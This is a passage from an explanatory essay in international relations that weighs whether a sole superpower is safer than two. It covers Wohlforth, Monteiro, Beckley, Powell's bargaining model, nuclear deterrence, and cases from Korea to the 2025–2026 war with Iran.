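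Layne wrote in 2006 that the predictions he and Waltz made in 1993 were "obviously" wrong, and gave three reasons. They had not seen how strongly lesser powers would be drawn to side with the leader as well as to oppose it. They had overlooked the internal problems that held back Russia, China, Germany and Japan. They had also underestimated how much harder it is to balance against an established leader than a rising one. But Layne still believed that dominance gives others a reason to build up their strength, and thought China's rise might confirm this.

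Layne also questioned what the low military spending of the 1990s meant. A country far behind the leader may sensibly build up its economy and technology before its military. Layne calls this "economic prebalancing" and thinks China was doing it. Other countries may arm so that they can act without the leader's permission, even if they don't fear an attack. If so, the calm that Wohlforth took for acceptance was partly due to countries waiting until they were stronger.

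Brooks and Wohlforth have replied mainly by asking what it takes to become a superpower. In 2002 they expected China to need at least a generation to become rich, and cited an estimate by China's intelligence agency that in 2020 China would have about a third to a half of American capabilities. By 2015 China was close to matching the United States in total output. Wohlforth then proposed defining a superpower as a country that could sustain security guarantees in Europe, Asia and the Middle East at once, which only the United States could do.

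He gave several reasons why China's output would not turn quickly into strength of that kind. Earlier challengers had populations roughly similar to the leader's, so by the time their economies were as large, their people were about as rich and their technology about as good. China has so many people that its economy can equal America's while its people remain much poorer. Modern weapons are also far harder to develop and use well than those of the 1940s, and China's population is ageing sooner than America's. *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2023) accepts that the American lead has shrunk but puts the United States safely above China and far above everyone else. Joshua Shifrinson replies in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023) that a rival can influence major decisions without the best technology, if it has enough that is "good enough".

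In 2002 Brooks and Wohlforth accused their critics of changing the standard for a sole superpower by expecting it to solve every problem alone. Wohlforth's 2015 test is open to a similar complaint, because the 1999 article relied on a lead in every element of power. The change also matters for safety. The case for peace depends on no other state thinking it could win a contest with the leader, and a country that cannot protect allies on three continents may still think it could win a war close to home.

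Another difficulty is that Gilpin's theory links the end of a leader's dominance with a great war. Wohlforth thinks such a war is exceedingly unlikely among countries that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and concludes that the American order will be harder to replace than earlier ones. But if nuclear weapons prevent such a war, they might also prevent one between two equal superpowers, and a single leader would then add less to safety than Wohlforth supposed in 1999.

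## The case that a sole superpower fights more small wars

Wohlforth's argument mainly explains why strong states leave one another alone, but Waltz worried about the weak ones. "Unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others," he wrote in 2000, even when the people who hold it mean well. He argued that with no serious enemy to hold them back, the leaders of a sole superpower can define peace and justice to suit themselves, and other governments cannot count on their restraint to last. Waltz applied to relations between countries the same distrust of unchecked power that the American founders had within their own.

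By 1991 the United States had few serious enemies left. General Colin Powell, then its highest-ranking officer, said he was "down to Castro and Kim Il Sung," who both ran small, poor countries that were losing Soviet support.

Waltz thought that a century of American conduct in Central America showed little self-restraint where no other power stood in the way. But some of his evidence dates from when the Soviet Union was also a superpower, which weakens his case. The United States sent 23,000 troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965 and undermined Salvador Allende's elected government in Chile a few years later, in large part because it feared communism. One can reply that Moscow had little reach in the Americas outside Cuba, so Washington was in effect unchecked there. In that case, though, a distant rival gave the United States a motive to interfere without restraining it.

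### How a small state ends up at war with the superpower

Waltz explained why a sole superpower might misuse its strength, but not how the wars would start. Monteiro tried to fill that gap. When there are two or more great powers, a small state threatened by one can turn to another for arms or protection. The quarrel then becomes one between great powers, which is dangerous but gives both a reason to be careful. A state at odds with a sole superpower has no other great power to turn to. Major powers such as Russia or France may sympathise, but they can't project much force far from home, and their own nuclear weapons already keep them safe, so they have little reason to risk helping.

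Most governments go along with the superpower. The exceptions, which Monteiro calls "recalcitrant minor powers", often have a local reason to resist. A superpower needs allies in each region, and those allies have enemies nearby. Iran, for example, has long been a rival of Israel and Saudi Arabia, both American partners. A government that finds the existing arrangement intolerable may also fight even when it is very unlikely to win. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, although all three knew they were weaker.

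Such a state fears the superpower, cannot deter it and cannot find a protector. Monteiro calls this position "extreme self-help". The state can only arm itself, so it strengthens its ordinary forces, prepares to fight by unconventional means and, if it can, works on nuclear weapons, which would make it one of the major powers that nobody can safely attack.

The superpower has good reasons to object to the small state's nuclear programme. Once the small state has a dependable arsenal, the superpower can no longer overthrow its government, and that is almost impossible to reverse. Neighbouring countries may start arming too, and other discontented governments may align with the new nuclear power. The superpower therefore demands that the programme stop. The small state has reason to refuse, because giving in would leave it permanently exposed, while holding out might let it get its weapons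 in time. The superpower can foresee this, so it is tempted to start a preventive war, attacking before its enemy grows stronger.

A superpower and a small state cannot easily settle a dispute over nuclear weapons with promises. The small state can agree to stop its weapons program and restart it in secret, and the superpower can offer only its word that it won't attack. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In a debate with reviewers of his book, Monteiro argued that the problem is worse when the small state has no patron (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3*). The small state gains more from a bomb when nobody else will protect it, and the superpower risks less by attacking when no other great power will intervene.

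A patron can deter an attack on a small state by adding a small risk of a much larger war, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a superpower thinks a hostile small state has a 50 percent chance of building nuclear weapons, which would do the superpower 40 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is then 20 units. If a war certain to stop the programme would do the superpower 12 units of harm, it attacks. Now suppose the small state has a patron, and attacking carries a 2 percent risk of also having to fight the patron, which would do another 1,000 units of harm. This raises the expected harm from attacking to 32 units, so the superpower waits.

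War can also begin when a small state misjudges what the superpower will tolerate. It may take a limited step, expecting the superpower to let it pass, and then find it hard to back down. Monteiro interprets the 1991 Gulf War and the war over Kosovo this way. One reason, which he credits to the political scientist Todd Sechser, is that a government that gives way once may face further demands. This helps explain why some weak governments fight when they are bound to lose, although Wohlforth's account implies they should yield.

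### Three strategies and the wars they invite

Monteiro thinks that a sole superpower has three broad military strategies to choose from. It can follow different ones in different regions.

| Strategy | What the superpower does | Wars it invites | Monteiro's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive dominance | Protects existing borders, alignments and the balance of power | Against minor powers that arm themselves or test its limits | American policy in most regions, 1990–2001 |
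| Offensive dominance | Tries to take territory, change other states' alignments or weaken them | Against minor powers that reject its demands or hurry to arm | American policy in the Middle East, 2001–2005 |
| Disengagement | Leaves a region to itself | Among the states of that region | American policy in Africa after 1994 |

On this view, even the mildest form of dominance can lead to war, because small states cannot be sure that the superpower will stay mild. They have more reason to fear a superpower that seeks change. In 2003 the United States set out to replace the Iraqi government and end its supposed weapons programmes. Saddam Hussein apparently hoped that France or Russia would prevent an invasion, or that American voters would not accept the casualties. France, Russia and China opposed the war at the United Nations but did little to stop it.

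A superpower that withdraws may spare its own soldiers, but Monteiro expects the states it leaves behind to compete as great powers do, on a smaller scale. Robert Lieber, whom he quotes, predicted that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would then have strong reasons to acquire nuclear weapons. The superpower also has to withdraw completely, ending its alliances and bringing home its forces from every region but its own. If it keeps some commitments, hostile small states will still fear it, and it may suffer the drawbacks of both dominance and withdrawal. This part of the theory is the most speculative, since the United States has never tried a withdrawal on that scale, which Monteiro himself finds hard to imagine.

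In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, a summary of the book he published the following year, Monteiro (2013) nonetheless recommended that the United States defend the military status quo and let other economies grow. He expected this to preserve the American military lead for decades, because large nuclear powers would then have little reason to challenge it. It would also mean frequent wars with small states, which he judged a fairly light burden for the United States, though presumably they would be a heavier one for the people living in those states.

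### Kargil

A superpower busy with one war has less attention and force to spare for preventing others. Monteiro illustrates this with the only war between two major powers in the period he studies. In May 1999, while the United States was bombing Yugoslavia, India discovered that Pakistani forces had crossed into the Kargil sector of Indian-controlled Kashmir. On 4 July, after the bombing had ended, President Clinton demanded that Pakistan withdraw, and it pulled back later that month.

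The timing fits the theory, but it is weak evidence. Monteiro notes that Pakistani officers had begun planning such an operation years earlier and that it may have followed the start of the bombing by coincidence. Indian troops used to leave many of the high posts in that area for the winter, so Pakistan had a local reason to move before they came back. India and Pakistan had also fought in 1965 and 1971, when there were two superpowers. Kargil may better support Wohlforth, since pressure from the dominant power helped end a war between two nuclear-armed states.

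### North Korea and Iran

North Korea's nuclear programme dates from the 1960s, but most of its development came after the country lost its Soviet patron. Through the 1990s the government kept the programme going without openly building a bomb, which Monteiro attributes to fear of an American attack. The fear was reasonable, as the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994. In January 2002 President George W. Bush called North Korea, Iran and Iraq an "axis of evil", and the following year he invaded Iraq. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told the Americans that their country had nuclear weapons, and it tested one in 2006.

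Monteiro expects preventive war in such cases, but the United States did not attack North Korea. He attributes this to North Korea's ability to do terrible damage to South Korea even without nuclear weapons, much of it with artillery within range of Seoul. A small state can therefore deter a superpower if it can hurt the superpower's ally badly enough.

North Korea's arsenal has since grown well beyond a handful of bombs. In August 2026, just after President Trump had put the number at 57, South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament that estimates typically ran from 80 to 120 weapons, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). Kim Jong Un had already announced a plan to expand the force "at an exponential rate", as CNA's *North Korea's Kim vows 'exponential' boost in nuclear forces* (2026) reported in June. In November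 he ruled out ever giving up the weapons and called for wider deployment of tactical ones, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, according to Israel National News' *Kim Jong Un vows to expand nuclear capabilities, rejects denuclearization* (2026).

This growth is harder for Monteiro to explain than the first few bombs were. In his theory, a state needs nuclear weapons to survive and is secure once it has enough to be sure of retaliating. Kim may think that a small force could not survive a surprise attack, which would fit the theory, but he may also want weapons for purposes other than survival. North Korea is also not entirely without allies. It signed defence treaties with China in 1961 and Russia in 2024, and neither has made it less eager to arm. Its neighbours have been calmer than the theory might suggest, since Ahn repeated that South Korea, which has an American security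 guarantee, does not plan to build its own bomb.

Monteiro traces the renewed growth of Iran's nuclear programme to the years around 1990. Ruhollah Khomeini, the supreme leader, had opposed nuclear weapons. He died and was succeeded by Ali Khamenei, whom Monteiro considers more favourable to them. Iran also learned of Iraq's secret programme and saw American forces stay in the region after the Gulf War. Monteiro considers the American forces the most important factor. In 2011 he expected Iran to keep seeking a nuclear capability and the United States to use force if necessary.

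For some years a settlement looked more likely. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, but the United States left the agreement in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged most of its enrichment plants, which make reactor fuel and can also make material for bombs. They attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* reports that the two sides agreed in June to stop fighting, but the truce broke down two weeks later, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. More strikes followed, and the nuclear dispute remains unsettled.

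The bombing has made it harder for Iran to prove that it has no weapons programme, even if it wants to. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectors. The inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (Israel National News, 2026) reported that later that month the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran readmit inspectors, who could not verify its stock of enriched uranium. The bombing was meant to reduce the danger of an Iranian nuclear weapon,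 but it has left Iran's enemies knowing less and possibly with more reason to strike again.

Iran looks mostly like the case Monteiro had in mind. A small state opposed the superpower and its regional allies, built up missiles and armed groups abroad, moved towards a nuclear capability and came under attack before it had a bomb. Neither Russia nor China fought on its side. But the American administration also spoke of changing the regime and punishing it for killing protesters, so prevention was not its only motive.

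How well this war supports the theory depends on whether the United States was still the only superpower in 2026. If it was, Monteiro predicted the war rather well. If Lind is right that China is a second superpower, the United States attacked a small state even though another superpower existed, and the number of superpowers cannot explain why that state had no patron.

### What Monteiro does not claim

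In an article subtitled *Why Unipolarity Is Not Peaceful*, Monteiro accepts that great-power war has been absent under unipolarity. He argues that scholars mistook this absence for peace in general, much as some had called the Cold War peaceful because the superpowers never fought each other directly.

His theory also does not rank the three kinds of order. In the article, he counts the years that great powers spent at war in each, but says he aims to identify routes to war under a sole superpower. In the 2015 roundtable, he called such comparisons "futile" because wars are too rare for the data to settle them. He also conceded to another reviewer, Jeffrey Taliaferro, that the theory does not fully explain which small states will resist, and that ideology is probably a factor.

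The theory shows how a sole superpower can end up fighting small states, but not that it would fight more of them than either of two superpowers would. To show that, it would also have to show that superpowers prevent more attacks on small states by protecting them than they provoke by competing with each other. The US interventions in the Dominican Republic and Vietnam are reasons to doubt this, because rivalry with the Soviet Union helped provoke both.

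### Beckley's objections

Michael Beckley, who reviewed the book in the same roundtable, argued that small states seek nuclear weapons mainly because of threats close to home, which exist whether there is one superpower or two. During the Cold War, only some small states had a great power's promise of protection, and most of those still developed nuclear weapons or considered doing so because they feared the promise would fail. France built its own bomb as an American ally, and South Korea began a secret programme in the 1970s.

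Beckley also observed that no country had started a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991. Every programme in Monteiro's examples began under two superpowers. Syria may be an exception to Beckley's claim, because Israel bombed a building there in 2007 that the IAEA later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Even so, one doubtful case in a quarter of a century would be weak evidence for the theory that losing a patron makes small states want nuclear weapons.

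Monteiro replied that the states most likely to resist the United States (Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea) already had nuclear programmes when the Cold War ended, so few candidates remained to start new ones. He argued that the important question was how these four cases developed. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 because it suspected a nuclear programme, Libya gave up its programme under an implied threat, Iran had just accepted limits under an open threat, and only North Korea got nuclear weapons.

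This answers the point about starting dates fairly well, but the four cases do not all show that fear of the superpower drives small states towards nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its work on weapons design in the autumn of 2003, a few months after American troops took Baghdad, though it kept developing enrichment. Libya renounced its programme in December 2003. The invasion of Iraq seems to have sped up North Korea's programme but made Iran and Libya more cautious.

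Beckley's best argument is that a sole superpower has less reason to attack small states, because no rival gains from their defiance, though he accepts that attacking them is easier. He would say that the figure of 40 for the harm in the earlier example is too high. If a hostile nuclear state matters only half as much when there is no rival for it to help, the harm from waiting falls to 10, below the 12 from war, and the superpower leaves it alone.

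Monteiro replied mainly that war is less of a burden when no patron can intervene, but he did not show that the stakes stay as high. The burden and the stakes probably both fall, and whether small wars become more common depends on which falls further.

The war with Iran fits poorly with what Beckley and Monteiro argued. Beckley expected a sole superpower to care less about small states, yet the United States attacked Iran twice in less than a year. Monteiro thought such wars would cost Washington little, but by November 2026 the Defense Department put this one's military cost at $48.3 billion, and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz had caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record. Wohlforth thought American leaders might learn from the war in Iraq. If they learn from this one, they will expect the next preventive war to cost more than 12, and may hold back even without a rival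 to stop them.

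## The case that the number of superpowers decides little

Beckley thought small states seek nuclear weapons because of enemies close to home, however many superpowers there are. Other scholars doubt that the number of superpowers explains much about war in general. Some credit nuclear weapons with the peace among the great powers since 1945. Others think that what states want, or how much they already have, matters more than how many of them are very strong. Most still think the number has some effect, so the disagreement is over how much it explains.

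### Nuclear weapons and the long peace

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the name "long peace" to the decades in which the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight each other. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so both had nuclear weapons for most of that time. This makes it hard to tell whether the peace came from having only two superpowers. Fear of retaliation might have restrained five great powers just as well as two.

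Waltz replied in his 1964 essay that there were two superpowers before there were two opposing nuclear arsenals. In 1979 he added that the two countries would have been far stronger than all others even without the bomb, in a passage that John Mueller quotes in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988). For four years only one of the two superpowers had nuclear weapons, which allows a small test. The Berlin blockade began and ended in those years without a war. But one arsenal may also deter, and Winston Churchill said in 1950 that only the American bomb protected Europe from an overwhelming attack. Waltz's reply therefore shows that nuclear weapons did not create the two-power order, but leaves open whether that order kept the peace.

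The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues in *The long peace, the end of the cold war* (1994) that the distribution of power does not determine what states do, and that theories built on it explain the Cold War badly. Soviet leaders gave up an empire and their country's leading role in the world, which a theory about two watchful rivals gave little reason to expect. Lebow also lists 26 countries, from Iceland to New Zealand, that he thinks have escaped the security dilemma with one another. Defenders of American dominance can answer that most of these countries were under American protection when they stopped fearing their neighbours. That doesn't explain Sweden, Switzerland or Ireland, which are on the list but stayed out of the Cold War alliances.

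In a later article, Lebow notes that Morgenthau dated the two-pole world to the mid-1950s at the earliest. By the end of 1955, both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. If Morgenthau's dating is right, the arsenals predate the two-pole world and Waltz's reply fails.

Gaddis gave weight to both explanations. He thought that having two superpowers encouraged caution, and that nuclear weapons made leaders pessimistic about what a war would bring. He thought satellites helped too, because they let each side see much of what the other was building. He also pointed to the few economic ties between the two countries, a softening of their ideologies, and unwritten rules such as leaving the other's sphere of influence alone. In *The Long Peace, by John Lewis Gaddis*, a review of the book that grew out of this work, Shattan objects that the thinking of Western policy-makers explains only part of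 Soviet-American relations, and describes Leninist doctrine as an "operational code" for seizing and keeping power.

In a later lecture, *The New Cold War History* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 1998), Gaddis argued that nuclear weapons had probably also prolonged the Cold War. By the early 1960s the Soviet bloc had put down a revolt in Hungary, split with China and backed down over missiles in Cuba, while capitalist economies had revived. Yet the Cold War lasted almost three more decades. Nuclear weapons may therefore have kept the two-power order going even if they did not create it.

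Mueller doubts both explanations. He argues that the Second World War, which killed some 50 million people, was frightening enough to deter another world war. Stalin knew what American industry could do, because the United States had sent him more than 400,000 trucks and nearly 2,000 locomotives. Even if Soviet forces had overrun Western Europe, they could not have stopped the United States from mobilising and wearing them down, as it had worn down Japan. Mueller compares nuclear war to jumping from the 50th floor and a repeat of the Second World War to jumping from the fifth, and argues that although the first is more terrifying, anyone reasonably content with life will avoid both.

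Mueller's argument depends on the number of powers more than it first appears to. He says that only two countries could have started another world war, and that both were satisfied with what they had won in 1945. All the great powers are more likely to be satisfied when there are fewer of them. If each had, for example, an independent one-in-ten chance of being seriously dissatisfied, the chance that at least one was would be 10 percent with one power, 19 percent with two and 41 percent with five.

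Mueller calls the postwar peace "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. If so, it could survive the loss of one superpower, as it did. Legro (2011), in *Sell Unipolarity?*, observes that great-power war was absent both before and after 1991, and suspects that nuclear deterrence or a change in attitudes to war explains both periods. This is reasonable but unproven, because the peace may have had a different cause in each period, first two superpowers watching each other and then one superpower having no equal to fight.

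The number of superpowers can matter more in smaller wars, because nuclear weapons do less to prevent them. North Vietnam fought the United States and Argentina fought Britain, even though only their opponents had nuclear weapons. Waltz (2000) accepts that nuclear weapons "decisively change how some states provide for their own" security, but maintains that the number of great powers does too. A superpower that fears nuclear war with its rival still has to decide which small states to arm, protect or attack. The near misses of the Cold War also suggest that deterrence was less reliable than its supporters assume.

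### An unclear cause

A theory that safety depends on the number of superpowers needs a clear way to count them. Wagner (1993), in *What was bipolarity?*, complains that nobody had clearly stated what separates a two-power world from a world of several powers. Some common definitions also imply behaviour that did not occur in the Cold War. Wagner thinks those years were unusual because the Soviet Union came close to dominating the Eurasian continent in peacetime, a position earlier states had reached only by winning a series of wars.

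If Wagner is right, the Cold War is poor evidence about two superpowers in general. There would still have been two superpowers if the second had been in South America, with Europe and Asia divided among middle-ranking states. But Western Europe would have had less reason to seek American protection, and the United States would have had less reason to keep an army in Germany.

Waltz's own count of the great powers shows how unsettled the idea of a pole was. Legro reports that in 1993 Waltz denied that the world had only one great power, because Russia could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that the two-power order did not depend on nuclear weapons. It also suggests that a country can remain a pole because of its missiles after losing most of its other advantages.

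Legro argues more broadly that scholars rarely compare the effect of the number of great powers with the effects of other causes, and that when they do, the other causes usually look stronger. He cites the political scientist Joseph Grieco, who found no solid grounds for thinking that the number systematically affects the likelihood of war. Legro also thinks the number is often the result of government decisions. After the First World War the United States was the strongest country, but it cut its army and refused to lead. In 1945 it produced about half of the world's output and had the only nuclear weapons, and it used that position to build alliances and institutions. In the 1990s it had no equal, yet it did rather little to remake the world until the attacks of September 2001.

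His best example is Germany in the 1930s, which joined the United States and the Soviet Union as a great power mainly because Hitler rearmed it in order to expand. Some scholars attribute the approach of the Second World War to this shift to three great powers. But Hitler's intention to expand came before the shift, so the shift cannot be the war's root cause. Thomas Wright likewise argues that world politics can take many paths under any one distribution of power, because states choose their strategies.

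Brooks and Wohlforth would answer that polarity refers to resources, not ambition. By that definition the United States was the sole superpower both in 1995, when it hesitated, and in 2003, when it invaded Iraq. Legro's American cases then show that a sole superpower has wide freedom of choice, which both Wohlforth and Monteiro accept. His German case is harder to dismiss, because Hitler changed the resources themselves. But few governments can do that, and Belgium could not have done it under any leader. Germany could become a top power by rearming because it already had a large population and a great deal of industry.

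A second answer is that critics are attacking an old theory. Wohlforth says that most recent work no longer tries to predict behaviour from the distribution of power alone, and studies how it combines with other causes. Monteiro, for instance, also considers the strategy a sole superpower chooses and the spread of nuclear weapons. Legro recommends much the same approach, so he and Wohlforth disagree less than the title of Legro's essay suggests. But this answer concedes a good deal to the critics, because if the effect of a sole superpower depends on its strategy, nobody can say whether one superpower is safer than two without also saying what each superpower would do.

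### Power and possession

Organski thought a large imbalance of power keeps the peace because the weaker side will give way. Supporters of an even balance think it restrains both sides' demands. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, points out that both effects operate at once. As a state grows weaker, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but its opponent also demands more. Powell built a mathematical model of bargaining to see which effect is stronger.

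Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A holds a share *q* and B holds the rest. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and A loses *c* by fighting, whether it wins or not. On average A gets *p* − *c* from a war, so it gains by fighting only if this is greater than *q*. Let *c* be 0.1. If A has an even chance of winning and holds half the territory, war would give it 0.4 instead of 0.5, so it stays at peace. If A is much stronger, with a 0.9 chance of winning, but already holds 0.9, war would give it 0.8 instead of 0.9, so it again stays at peace. If A has a 0.9 chance of winning but holds only half, war would give it 0.8 instead of 0.5, so it has a reason to fight.

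Likewise, B gains by fighting only if 1 − *p*, minus its own cost, is greater than 1 − *q*. At most one side wants to fight, because for both to gain, they would together have to get more than the whole territory out of a war that costs them both something.

Even then, the two states can avoid war. If B knows that A would get 0.8 from fighting, it can offer A 0.8 and keep 0.2. B would expect to gain nothing from a war, because its one-in-ten chance of winning only offsets its cost of 0.1. War becomes possible in the model when neither state knows how much fighting would cost the other. A state with a low cost is a determined one, so B has to guess how determined A is.

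Suppose war would cost B 0.4, and B believes it could cost A anything from 0 to 1. Offering A 0.9 would remove all risk of war but leave B with only 0.1. Conceding nothing carries a 40 percent risk of war and is worth 0.18 to B on average. B does best by raising A's share from 0.5 to 0.6, which carries a 30 percent risk of war and is worth 0.19 on average. B knows the true odds of winning and still runs the risk, so war doesn't require either side to overrate its own strength.

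Powell shows that when each state's cost could be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of war is *d* − *d*², where *d* is the gap between *p* and *q*. Once the gap reaches a half, the chance stays at 25 percent.

| A's chance of winning (*p*) | A's present share (*q*) | Who gains by fighting if it costs each side 0.1 | Chance of war if costs are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Nobody | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Nobody | 0 |
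| 0.9 | 0.7 | A | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | A | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | B | 24% |

Changing the assumed range of costs would change the percentages but not the zeros. As long as neither state enjoys taking risks, the danger is lowest when each side's share matches its strength. Both equal and very unequal states can therefore be at peace or close to war. This may be why statistical studies of the subject disagree, since they have generally measured strength but not how satisfied each state was with its share. Powell admits he has no good way of measuring satisfaction either, which makes the theory difficult to test.

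The number of superpowers can still matter in the model, because a patron can change a small state's chances. Suppose a small state and a superpower each hold half of what they dispute, and help from a second superpower gives the small state an even chance in a war. There is then no danger of war, as the first row of the table shows. If the patron collapses, the superpower's chance of winning rises to 0.9 while the shares stay the same, and the risk of war rises to 24 percent. If the small state later gives up most of what it holds, the risk disappears again. Monteiro's small states without a patron look much like the small state after its patron collapses but before it gives anything up. On this reading, losing the second superpower is dangerous mainly until the weaker states have made concessions.

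Powell's model has only two states, so it cannot show how coalitions form, and it holds their strength fixed. Powell (2004) argued that a commitment problem can also make bargaining fail, even when both sides know everything about each other. A declining state may fight now because it expects a worse bargain later, and Dale Copeland thinks such fears lie behind most major wars. The arrival of a second superpower could create such a commitment problem, because the leader might accept today's division of influence with a rising rival but doubt that the rival will still accept it in ten years.

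### What kind of superpower

G. John Ikenberry, who helped write the standard definition of a pole, puts more weight on how the leading state organises the world around it than on the number of poles. In Legro's summary, Ikenberry sees the United States as the "Grand Central Station" of world politics. Other countries trade, borrow and settle disputes through institutions that the United States built, and many of them benefit. The more countries use the system, the more useful it becomes and the harder it is for a challenger to offer something better. Ikenberry therefore thinks the order could outlast the American lead that created it.

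Institutions can also make a strong country less frightening by giving weaker ones a way to object. In 2003 the United States lifted its tariffs on imported steel after the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The ruling was probably not the only reason, since the European Union had threatened to retaliate, but it made that retaliation lawful.

The two Cold War camps make a useful comparison because each was led by a nuclear-armed superpower and the number of superpowers was the same for both. In 1966 France left NATO's military command and told American troops to leave, and they did. Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, and Soviet tanks crushed the attempt. If safety includes freedom from coercion, it matters a great deal which country the superpower is. The contrast is weaker in Latin America, though, where the United States sent troops into the Dominican Republic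 in 1965.

Those who emphasise the number of superpowers can reply that Washington treated Western Europe well partly because it was competing with Moscow. But twelve countries joined NATO between 1999 and 2009, after that competition had ended, which suggests that the appeal of allying with Washington did not depend on it. Several of them, however, joined because they still feared Russia.

Graham Allison, writing in Foreign Affairs in 2018, objected to crediting the American-led order with seven decades of peace. Two opposed camps fought the Cold War during the first four decades, and he agreed with Gaddis that peace in those years was an unintended result of their struggle. He also noted that the United States, which led the order, invaded two countries in the first 17 years of this century. Before invading Iraq in 2003, it sought the United Nations Security Council's approval, failed to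 get it and went ahead. The order's institutions made the war harder to justify but did not prevent it, as Waltz would have expected.

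## Whether a rival restrains a dominant state

When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, no other country tried to stop it by force. Waltz and others who distrust unchecked power think an equal rival might have made the Americans hesitate. But a rival can also give a superpower new reasons to intervene.

A second superpower can hold back the first by threatening to fight. If it doesn't want to fight, it can arm the country under attack, which makes the war longer and more expensive for the attacker. Weaker countries can also turn to it for help. In July 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan Dam, and Egypt later got the money from the Soviet Union. Knowing this can happen gives a superpower a reason to treat weaker countries better. It also has a reason to control its own allies, because a reckless ally could start a war between the two superpowers.

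A rival can restrain a dominant state only if that state's leaders take the danger seriously, so the best evidence is what they said and wrote while deciding how far to go.

### The limits in Korea and Vietnam

On 11 April 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, who had publicly called for an attack on China. Chinese troops had been fighting in Korea since the previous autumn. In a speech that day, *Report to the American People on Korea* (1951), Truman said the United States was not bombing China or helping the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan to land on the mainland because this would mean "a very grave risk of starting a general war".

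The speech is equally good evidence that rivalry brought the Americans into Korea. Truman called the North's attack part of a plan to conquer all of Asia. He would hardly have sent an army to a country outside the American defence line if he had thought the war was purely Korean. Fear of the Soviet Union therefore helps explain both why Americans fought in Korea and why they did not fight in China.

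Soviet leaders set limits too. They sent pilots to fight American aircraft over Korea, but in disguise. Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that American officials knew about the pilots and kept quiet because the public might have demanded retaliation (reviewed in Preble 2019, *Covert Wars, To What End?*).

Fear of a wider war restrained the United States less in October 1950, when MacArthur assured Truman that China was very unlikely to enter the Korean War and that American aircraft would slaughter any troops who tried. George Ball recalled that mistake in January 1966, when he argued against resuming the bombing of North Vietnam in his *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*. He thought the United States could do "almost anything we like in the South" with little danger of bringing in China or the Soviet Union, but that sustained bombing of the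 North would probably lead to war with China in six to nine months. He argued that nobody knew how much China would tolerate and that the Americans would find out only by going too far.

Ball also explained how arming a country can widen a war. North Vietnam was installing more anti-aircraft missiles with foreign help. To protect their aircraft, the Americans would have to destroy the missiles, which would kill Russians or Chinese and pressure both governments to do more.

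Johnson resumed the bombing within days. Over the next few years American aircraft hit the fuel stores, power stations and airfields that Ball had wanted to leave alone, and in 1972 President Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong harbour. China sent engineers and anti-aircraft troops but never an army like the one in Korea, so Ball was too pessimistic about the bombing. Still, the United States never invaded the North, and fear of China was a large part of the reason. China and North Vietnam encouraged that fear, and the CIA commissioned a study of their efforts, Cohen's *The Sino-Vietnamese Effort to Limit American Actions in the Vietnam War*.

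*Washington Deterred* (Walton, 2002) argues that worry about China played an important part in every American decision on escalation in Vietnam, and that it made American strategy so unsound that it undermined the whole war effort. That worry may still have made the world safer, because a war between the United States and China would probably have been worse than the war in Vietnam, terrible as that was.

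China, though, was not a superpower. In 1951 it had a close ally in the Soviet Union, but by 1966 the two had quarrelled so badly that Ball thought an attack on China would trigger their defence treaty only "in principle". The Americans feared China largely because it had a huge army next door and had used it before. A sole superpower would have faced the same army, so some of the restraint in Korea and Vietnam did not depend on there being two superpowers.

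### Suez in 1956 and the alert of October 1973

Waltz cites Suez to show that a superpower can overrule its allies, but the crisis also shows that competition with a rival can give it a reason to do so. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October 1956 under a secret plan with Britain and France, which then attacked to take back the Suez Canal. On 1 November John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told the National Security Council that the Soviet Union would win over the newly independent countries if the United States did not lead the opposition to the attack. Washington refused to help Britain during a run on the pound, and the British cabinet accepted a ceasefire on 6 November.

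The day before Britain accepted a ceasefire in the 1956 Suez crisis, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France. Historians generally think this threat mattered much less than the pressure on the pound. The Soviet Union therefore helped Egypt mainly by competing with the United States for the goodwill of former colonies, which gave the Americans a reason to oppose the invasion. Even that competition may not have been decisive, since President Eisenhower was angry that his allies had deceived him and might have opposed them anyway.

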